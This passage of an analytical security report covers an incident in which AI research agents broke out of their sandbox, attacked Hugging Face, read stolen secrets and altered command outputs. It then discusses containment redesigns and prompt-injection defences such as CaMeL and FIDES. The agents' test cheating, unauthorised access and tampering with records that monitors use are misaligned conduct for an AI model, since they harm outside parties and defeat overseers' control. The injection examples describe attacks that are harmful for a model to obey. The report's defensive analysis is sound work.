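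The restarted tests involved at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, had six days on site and more than a thousand long transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. They warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. Their count of agents on the board is less affected because it comes largely from a text search.

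The agents' aim would have been hard to predict. They had already worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks, but believed an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A boundary that blocked only the services an agent had an obvious reason to visit might well have left Hugging Face reachable.

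OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in on 20 July, nine days after agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

### What the agents reached and which control held

The agents also got into OpenAI's own research systems. At 14:43 UTC on 19 July, more than two and a half hours after the alert, they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including the package server's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. They gained administrator control of a research cluster and created new network entry points that could have exposed some internal systems to the internet. This access let them change the network boundary and perhaps interfere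 with the alarms. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data.

At Hugging Face, agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its published software was clean and that it found no tampering with public models.

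Hugging Face's dataset-loading software had a list of permitted addresses, and when agents told it to fetch something from elsewhere, it refused before making any connection. Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, a security vendor's analysis, concludes that controls succeeded when they put something out of reach and failed when they depended on somebody noticing. The address list supports the first half of this conclusion, although it closed only one route and the agents found others that involved no outside fetch. The second half is too strong, because Hugging Face ended the intrusion as a result of its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts. Detection was slow, however. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the activity inside Hugging Face at about two and a half days.

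### OpenAI's redesign

On 20 July OpenAI cut the research containers off from the package server and initially denied them all outbound access. It later removed the server from the research environment. OpenAI accepted that strict controls would slow research. Its longer-term design, published in August, restores some access under new rules.

| Change | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster | A single failure could open a way out |
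| No direct or transitive internet access for high-risk work | A permitted service had its own internet connection |
| Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced | Agents could go round the boundary through a less protected service |
| Controls that stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries | Agents with administrator control created new connections |
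| Tools to halt every run of a given type | Stopping the tests on 19 July took hours |

The second network layer, like the independent filters in military guards, adds much only if it does not fail for the same reasons as the first. An administrator account that can change both layers would let them fail together, so OpenAI needs to control the outer layer from systems that the research cluster cannot reach. The credentials that agents collected on 19 July suggest this is a practical concern.

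High-risk agents may still use a service that holds stored copies of internet content. Other research work can get approval to fetch live pages through the same service, so the service needs an internet connection, much as the package server did. OpenAI has to prevent a high-risk agent from triggering a live fetch or leaving a request that a less restricted agent could find and carry out. The second danger is realistic, since the agent that left the note on 12 May had reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file it lacked.

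OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI used records of the incident to improve its detection, so an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour may be harder to catch. The accompanying rule for staff may matter more, since it requires them to pause the activity in the most serious cases unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so if it had been classed among the most serious, staff would have had to pause the run.

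Agents should also be unable to alter the records that monitors rely on. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made one command look like another or changed its output. These were small trials aimed at the automated scorer. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but this is hard to reconcile with those transcripts. Recording network traffic outside the sandbox would give investigators a second record to compare with the logs.

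Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

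### Would a data diode have prevented the incident?

Dutta claims in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout* that one-way hardware would have blocked the attack at every stage. Dutta is a product marketing manager at OPSWAT, which sells data diodes, and the article promotes two of the company's products. But vendors are not alone in wanting stronger isolation. Alspach reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts think tests of the most capable models may need a fully isolated environment.

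Dutta proposes putting the agents and a package server on an isolated network. Approved packages would arrive through a diode, and nothing could leave. Even agents with complete control of the server could not have used it to reach the internet. The diode offers a stronger guarantee on that link than OpenAI's new firewalls, which depend on software that could contain another unknown flaw.

The claim about every stage goes too far, as some of the main events show.

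| Event | Would an inbound-only package feed have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through the package server | Yes |
| Agents reached the internet through WebCache in May | Only if OpenAI had closed WebCache too |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes, if no other route led out |
| Agents left messages for each other on the server | No |
| Agents took control of the server | No |
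| Agents read secrets inside OpenAI | Only if the secrets were outside the isolated network |

The feed would also have been awkward to run. An isolated server cannot download a missing package, so staff outside would have to choose packages in advance or copy entire registries. New versions would arrive late, and harmful code in an approved package would still get in. A missing package could make a task impossible, and two of the earliest incidents in May began with agents looking for a file they could not get.

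Besides packages, the sandbox has to receive commands from a model and return the results, which requires a two-way connection. To isolate the agents completely, OpenAI would have to put the computers that run the model on the isolated network as well. Researchers would then need another way to start tests and get the results out, perhaps through a second diode or a guard. Part of OpenAI's research environment ran in a public cloud, where customers cannot normally install their own network hardware.

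These drawbacks seem acceptable for hacking tests that need a known set of packages. They are harder to justify for thousands of varied research tasks, where frequent requests for new software would tempt staff to add a two-way connection. OpenAI's ban on transitive access for high-risk work is meant to achieve much the same result through software. It leaves more room for exceptions, which makes it easier to use but also increases the chance of mistakes.

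### From containing agents to protecting data

OpenAI built this boundary mainly to keep agents away from the outside world. The same weaknesses would matter to an organisation that wants to keep data in, but it would need a stricter boundary because a leak may take only one message. By comparison, Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers.

Even a package server with no flaws could leak data if it fetched packages on demand. When an agent requests a package that the server lacks, the server passes the name to an outside registry. A 50-character name made of lower-case letters, digits and hyphens can carry 50 × log₂ 37 ≈ 260 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. If the server accepted only names from an approved list of 500,000 packages, each request could carry at most about 19 bits. A diode that made the package feed inbound-only would stop requests from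 leaving, so it is even more useful for protecting data than for containing an attack.

A fast response also helps less with stolen data than with stolen credentials. Hugging Face could cut the agents off and replace its credentials, but a power plant cannot make ten years of equipment histories secret again once a competitor has a copy. Stopping an agent within 30 minutes of an alert may therefore be too late.

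The plant's maintenance agent needs far fewer packages than OpenAI's researchers did. Suppose it writes short programs to analyse vibration readings. Engineers can install a few dozen packages in advance, on storage that the agent can only read, and review requests for others once a month. Each session should have its own login and working storage, which the plant deletes when the session ends. Otherwise, one session could save a malicious instruction from a supplier's manual in a file that the next session reads.

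The order queue is harder because every session has to write to it. The agent also needs to know what earlier sessions have ordered, or it may buy the same seal twice. The plant can let the agent look up a catalogue number and receive only the quantity on order and the delivery date, each from a fixed range. Two sessions could still signal to each other through the quantities they order, but this would require actual orders for pump seals, which the buyer would probably question.

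## CaMeL and other controls on data flow inside an agent

The guard on the power plant's network inspects each order after the maintenance agent has written it. By then the agent has read the equipment histories, the catalogue pages and the engineer's request in one context, so the guard cannot determine which of them a particular word came from or who wanted the order. An order for two pump seals is legitimate if an engineer asked for it and a breach if the agent was following a sentence in a catalogue, but the order looks the same in both cases. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging an agent's action requires knowing whose instruction led to it, what the user wanted and which flows of information the organisation permits.

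Network controls work best when an agent lacks either secrets or an outgoing channel, but many useful agents need both. In 2025 Microsoft repaired EchoLeak, a flaw in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, report that a single email from an outsider could make the assistant release confidential data. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes similar attacks on a dozen products to a combination that the maintenance agent also has: private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out.

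Information flow control tracks each piece of data while the agent works on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives some support for this approach. It analyses eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure to control information flow in every one.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a Google DeepMind design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It assumes that hostile text will sometimes fool a language model and limits what the model can then do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's three parts, which this report gives plainer names.

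- The planner is a language model that sees the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program for the task and never sees the documents that the program retrieves.
- The reader is a language model that extracts facts from those documents when the program calls it. It has no tools, so it cannot send or change anything.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It calls the tools, stores the results, and labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers.

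Willison proposed the split between planner and reader in 2023. It stops an attacker from adding steps to the task, but the attacker may still change a value that a planned step uses. For instance, if a user asks the agent to email a report to a colleague, a hostile document might supply the wrong address. CaMeL's labels are meant to catch this. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

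### One parts order through CaMeL

Imagine that an engineer asks the maintenance agent to order two new seals for feed pump 3 from a supplier called Harlow, for delivery by 14 December. The planner might write this program:

```
history   = read_history("feed pump 3")
catalogue = read_catalogue("Harlow", "seals")
part      = ask_reader("Which catalogue number fits this pump?",
                       history, catalogue)
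send_order("Harlow", part, 2, "14 December")
```

The interpreter runs it line by line.

1. It fetches the pump's history from the replica and labels it as readable only by plant staff. Contractors wrote some of the notes, so it also labels the history as untrusted.
2. It fetches Harlow's page from the nightly catalogue copy. Anyone may read the page, but it too is untrusted.
3. It gives both texts to the reader, which returns a catalogue number. The number inherits the restrictions on both texts, so it is untrusted and only plant staff may read it.
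4. It runs the policy for sending orders. The supplier, quantity and date came from the engineer's request, so they pass. The catalogue number fails, because Harlow is not one of its permitted readers.

The label in step 3 depends on where the number came from, not on what it looks like. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such designs by Garby, Gordon and Sands, has a similar example in which an address that the reader extracts from an untrusted email keeps its untrusted label.

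Suppose Harlow's page contains a sentence telling AI agents to email the pump's history to a stranger. The planner never receives that sentence. The reader does and may try to follow it, but it has no email tool, and the program contains no step that sends an email. At most, the sentence can make the reader return the wrong catalogue number.

The refusal in step 4 would also block every legitimate order, so the plant has to write an exception. Security engineers call a permitted release of confidential data "declassification" and a permitted use of untrusted data "endorsement". One rule could provide both here by letting the interpreter release a catalogue number if it appears on the engineers' own list of parts that fit the pump named in the request. A hostile sentence could then still make the plant buy the wrong seal, but only one that fits the pump.

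A different program might not need the exception for confidential data. If the plant keeps a register of pump models that suppliers may see, the planner can look up the model there without opening the history. The catalogue number would still be untrusted, but Harlow could read it.

CaMeL's policy runs only when the program reaches the step in question. In a long task, the agent might spend an hour reading documents before the interpreter refuses to send a free-text email because nobody asked an engineer to approve it. CaMeLoT, an extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, looks for such mistakes before the program starts. It converts the program into a map of every state the program can pass through, then uses a model checker, which is software that searches all the paths. A rule for the plant might be

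Always(email to a supplier ⇒ an engineer has approved it).

If any path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path and the planner can add the missing approval step. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as a spending limit, still need CaMeL's check at run time.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, travel and workplace chat. Testers plant hostile instructions in the material the agent reads, then count how many tasks it completes and how many attacks succeed. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) proposes a rival design and compares it with CaMeL and an undefended agent. These are the results with the model Qwen3-max.

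| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 66.3% | 55.2% | 21.2% | 6.3 seconds |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 45.2% | 0% | 81.7 seconds |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 62.1% | 0% | 10.3 seconds |

CaMeL stopped every attack but failed at about a third of the tasks that the undefended agent could do. It also took 13 times as long, because writing and running the program requires repeated calls to the model. For a plant that places 20 orders a day, the failed tasks would be a bigger problem than the delay, which would add up to only about 25 minutes of computer time a day.

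The comparison comes from the makers of a competing product, who had little reason to get the best results from CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include one of CaMeL's designers, found that CaMeL needs careful preparation. The planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so someone must first document exactly what each tool returns.

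Peters-Gill and colleagues also tried CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks such as finding which sensors on a chiller could reveal an overheating compressor. A coordinating agent gave parts of each task to four specialist agents. Protecting every agent with CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss seems to shrink as models improve, but the evidence is limited to two strong models and 112 tasks.

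Most of the failures happened because the program was fixed too early. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a pump's history can look up another document, while CaMeL can only follow paths that the planner anticipated. In some less visible failures, a specialist agent that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates, and the program carried on. The maintenance agent could therefore order a seal for the wrong pump without any attacker involved. Its programs should compare the machine number in each result with the one in the request.

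CaMeL's perfect score on AgentDojo also did not carry over to some other tests. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-max, attacks that placed hostile text in a tool description succeeded 12.3% of the time against CaMeL and 38.1% against the undefended agent. CaMeL's planner treats those descriptions as trustworthy, which probably explains the result. A plant that writes its own tool descriptions would avoid most of this risk. In another set of tests, which spread an attack over many steps, 35.2% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 76.3% against the undefended agent.

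Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks against each model they tested. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. But these attacks were fixed in advance. According to the paper, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model in a large public competition. A resistant model may be enough on its own for an agent that handles nothing confidential. The plant cannot recall its equipment histories after a leak, so it has more reason to accept CaMeL's drawbacks.

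### FIDES and its label rules

CaMeL's main weakness is that it commits to a program before seeing any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model choose one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Every value has a label (*i*, *R*), where *i* is trusted or untrusted and *R* is the set of people who may read it. When the agent combines two values, FIDES works out the new label as follows.

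- The result is trusted only if both values are trusted.
- The permitted readers are *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, the people who may read both values.

Applying these rules to everything in the agent's context would soon stop the agent from acting, because a single catalogue page would make the whole context untrusted. So when a result would add a restriction to the context, FIDES stores it under a name such as "catalogue page 1" and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the stored page to a tool without reading the page itself. If it needs a fact from the page, it can query a second model that has no tools, much as CaMeL does.

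The second model's answer can be limited to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. FIDES records the limit in the label, so a policy can allow a yes or no from an untrusted page while blocking a paragraph from the same page. The maintenance agent could ask whether a catalogue lists a seal as discontinued, see the answer, and decide whether to look for a substitute. A hostile page could make the answer wrong, but it could not put an instruction into a yes or no.

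Before each tool call, FIDES can enforce two policies.

1. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if its label is trusted.
2. A tool may send a value to a set of recipients *C* only if *C* ⊆ *R*, meaning that every recipient is allowed to read the value.

The plant would need both policies. If it had only the policy on recipients, a hostile catalogue page could still make the agent cancel an order, because cancelling reveals no secret. The policy on consequences alone would let the agent send confidential data to an outsider whenever the instruction came from trusted text. An engineer might have meant to authorise that, but might also have forgotten that the file was confidential.

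Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, which is much older than today's models. The table gives simple averages of the completion rates in AgentDojo's four settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, policies switched off | 21 | 61% |
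| FIDES, policies switched on | 0 | 50% |

The policies stopped the attacks in both kinds of agent. Hiding data in named storage recovered some of the tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked. The gain was about eight percentage points on average, and 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. The tested version did not include the limited answers, so the results do not show how much those would help.

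The averages obscure a large difference between settings. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 41%, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent with policies. The policies allowed many travel tools to use untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaked, so hiding the data brought little benefit. GPT-4o also handled the named storage badly. An organisation should check that its policies actually restrict a task before adding this machinery.

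The zeros also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Costa and colleagues excluded some cases that AgentDojo had counted, including ones where hostile text changed the wording of an answer without changing the agent's actions or breaking confidentiality. FIDES does not guarantee protection against such changes. For example, no policy on tool calls would stop a contractor's note from making the maintenance agent describe a failing bearing as sound.

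### Release checks that the model cannot skip

In CaMeL and FIDES, ordinary software makes the final decision. Many other products give the model written rules about when to share data and rely on it to apply them. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) found that outsiders could persuade an agent to bypass such rules when the model had to judge whether they applied.

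Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, which intercepts every attempt to write or share data. The model cannot switch it off or decide that it doesn't apply. FlowSeal stores the owner of each protected record and a list of the records the agent has read. It always allows messages to approved recipients and always blocks messages to banned ones. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the proposed message with the protected records and labels the message "safe" or "blocked".

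In one test, FlowSeal reduced the share of protected items that leaked from 52.2% to 0.5%. Across all the tests, between 0 and 3.3% leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences. Most organisations would probably accept this small loss.

A model still has to compare the message with the records, and FlowSeal's guarantee fails whenever that model judges wrongly. This model is harder to mislead than the agent because it never sees the conversation with the outsider, but it does see the proposed message, and an outsider may have influenced the wording. The tests also left out prompt injection, which Shim and colleagues treat as a separate problem. FlowSeal would therefore complement a design like CaMeL but could not replace it.

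Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as having a policy engine that checks labels by fixed rules. Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves all its policy enforcement to the language model and would be vulnerable to the same persuasion. They did not test FIDES, so their criticism is an opinion about its design, and they seem to be mistaken about how it enforces policies.

### What carries over from military guards

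CaMeL's interpreter works much like a guard because it sits between an author that isn't fully trusted and a channel to the outside. Only some of a guard's protections work inside an agent.

| Protection in a military system | Counterpart inside an agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| A classification label on each message | Source and reader labels on each value | Well, if the original labels are right |
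| Every message passes through the checks | The interpreter checks every tool call | Well, if the agent has no other way to act |
| Release rules written in advance | A policy for each tool | Well for fixed fields, poorly for free text |
| One-way hardware | None | Not at all |

Labels are more useful inside the agent because they can follow a single catalogue number instead of a whole document. But someone has to assign the original labels, and the right ones are not always obvious. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, although a recipient may have shared it more widely. At the plant, one equipment record might contain both reliable sensor readings and a contractor's free-text note that staff can't trust. FIDES can label each field separately, so the plant could mark the note as untrusted and still use the readings.

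A correct record of where data came from can also be misleading. In Li and colleagues' tests, five unauthorised payments got through because the user's own request named the attacker's account as that of a new landlord. If an engineer at the plant copied a false supplier's details from an email into a request, the interpreter would likewise treat them as trusted because they came from the engineer. A separate list of approved suppliers would catch this.

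Labels must also stay attached when data moves from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately with CaMeL did not always protect the group. The coordinating agent sometimes put text from a document into its request to a specialist, and the specialist treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. Attacks succeeded only 0.2% of the time on average. After the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against any of the five models. The tests ran without any policies on who may receive data, so they show that attackers could not add steps, but not that confidential data would not leak.

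Checking every action, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls complete mediation, is easy when an agent has four simple tools but much harder if one of them runs arbitrary commands. The interpreter then receives only a request to run a command, which might read any file or contact any address. The software that does the checking must also be protected from the agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four widely used agents that run on people's own computers. In all four, the file access controls ran with the same privileges as the component that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took over that component could also defeat the controls.

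No control inside an agent is as strong as a data diode, which stays one-way even if all the software around it fails. An interpreter's guarantee depends on the operating system, the policies, the labels and the interpreter's own code. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby, Gordon and Sands found a fault in CaMeL's interpreter, which can miss the influence of a condition on a value. For example, a program might set an order to "routine" and change it to "urgent" only if a contractor's note mentions a leak. If the note doesn't mention one, the order stays "routine" and that value keeps its trusted label, even though the note determined the outcome.

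Better code can fix this fault, but others may remain, so the plant should keep the diode in front of the replica and the guard in front of the internet. If the interpreter wrongly releases a value, the guard still limits the order to four checked fields. The interpreter also helps the guard by tracking whether the supplier's name came from an engineer or from a web page.

### Too many labels and too many approvals

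Labels accumulate as an agent works, and they stay unless someone writes an exception. After a long task, almost every value may be labeled both confidential and untrusted, and the policies then block nearly everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

Researchers are looking for ways to measure which parts of its input a model used, for example by removing one document and checking whether the answer changes. If removing the pump's history never changed the catalogue number, the number would probably not need the history's label. That evidence may be good enough for an internal report, but it is a weak basis for releasing a secret, because an attacker could look for cases where the measurement is wrong.

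Another remedy is to ask a person for approval whenever a policy blocks something, but this works only if the requests are rare. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Li and colleagues note that people accept the vast majority of permission requests. Suppose the maintenance agent handles 20 orders a day and asks for approval at each of the four steps in the program above. The engineer would see 80 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, and would soon approve them without reading. If the agent asked only when a part was missing from the approved list, the engineer might see one or two requests a day.

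A request that reads only "Allow send_order?" gives the engineer almost no basis for a decision. A useful one would show the exact catalogue number, the document it came from and the rule that blocked the call. The interpreter can supply these details from its labels. It should not show an explanation written by the agent, because hostile text may have shaped it.

Engineers who approve the same exception every week should turn it into a rule and make someone responsible for reviewing it. Signed documents can help, but a signature from Harlow proves only that Harlow issued the catalogue.

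### Leakage through the agent's choices

Even if every value were labeled perfectly, confidential data could still leak through the program's choice of action. Suppose the planner writes a program that orders a hardened seal if the pump has failed more than three times this year and a standard seal otherwise. The engineer's request supplied both part numbers, so neither is confidential and the policy allows either order. But Harlow can infer from the order whether the pump has failed more than three times.

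Costa and colleagues say that FIDES guarantees what they call explicit secrecy: confidential data does not flow directly into anything an outsider can see. The guarantee does not cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of tools or the order and timing of their use. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a related weakness in CaMeL, where untrusted text can influence which branch runs in a program the planner has already written. For example, a false note about a fourth failure would make the plant buy the more expensive seal.

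Noninterference, a stricter standard, would prevent the leak by requiring that confidential data have no effect on what outsiders see. Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because an agent that had read a confidential file could then use almost no tools with visible effects. The maintenance agent could read the histories or order parts, but it could not do what the plant wanted it for, which was to choose parts based on the histories.

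The plant can still limit the damage by counting the possible orders, as it did for requests to the catalogue. It can also limit what the agent learns from refusals. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a leak in the way CaMeL retries after a failure, because whether a policy refused a call can itself depend on confidential data. The interpreter should therefore stop after a refusal and pass the task to an engineer.

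The plant should not leave choices that reveal too much to the agent. For example, if buying a part would reveal to a competitor that a turbine is about to shut down, a buyer can order the part earlier, in a larger stock order, so that the date reveals nothing about the fault.
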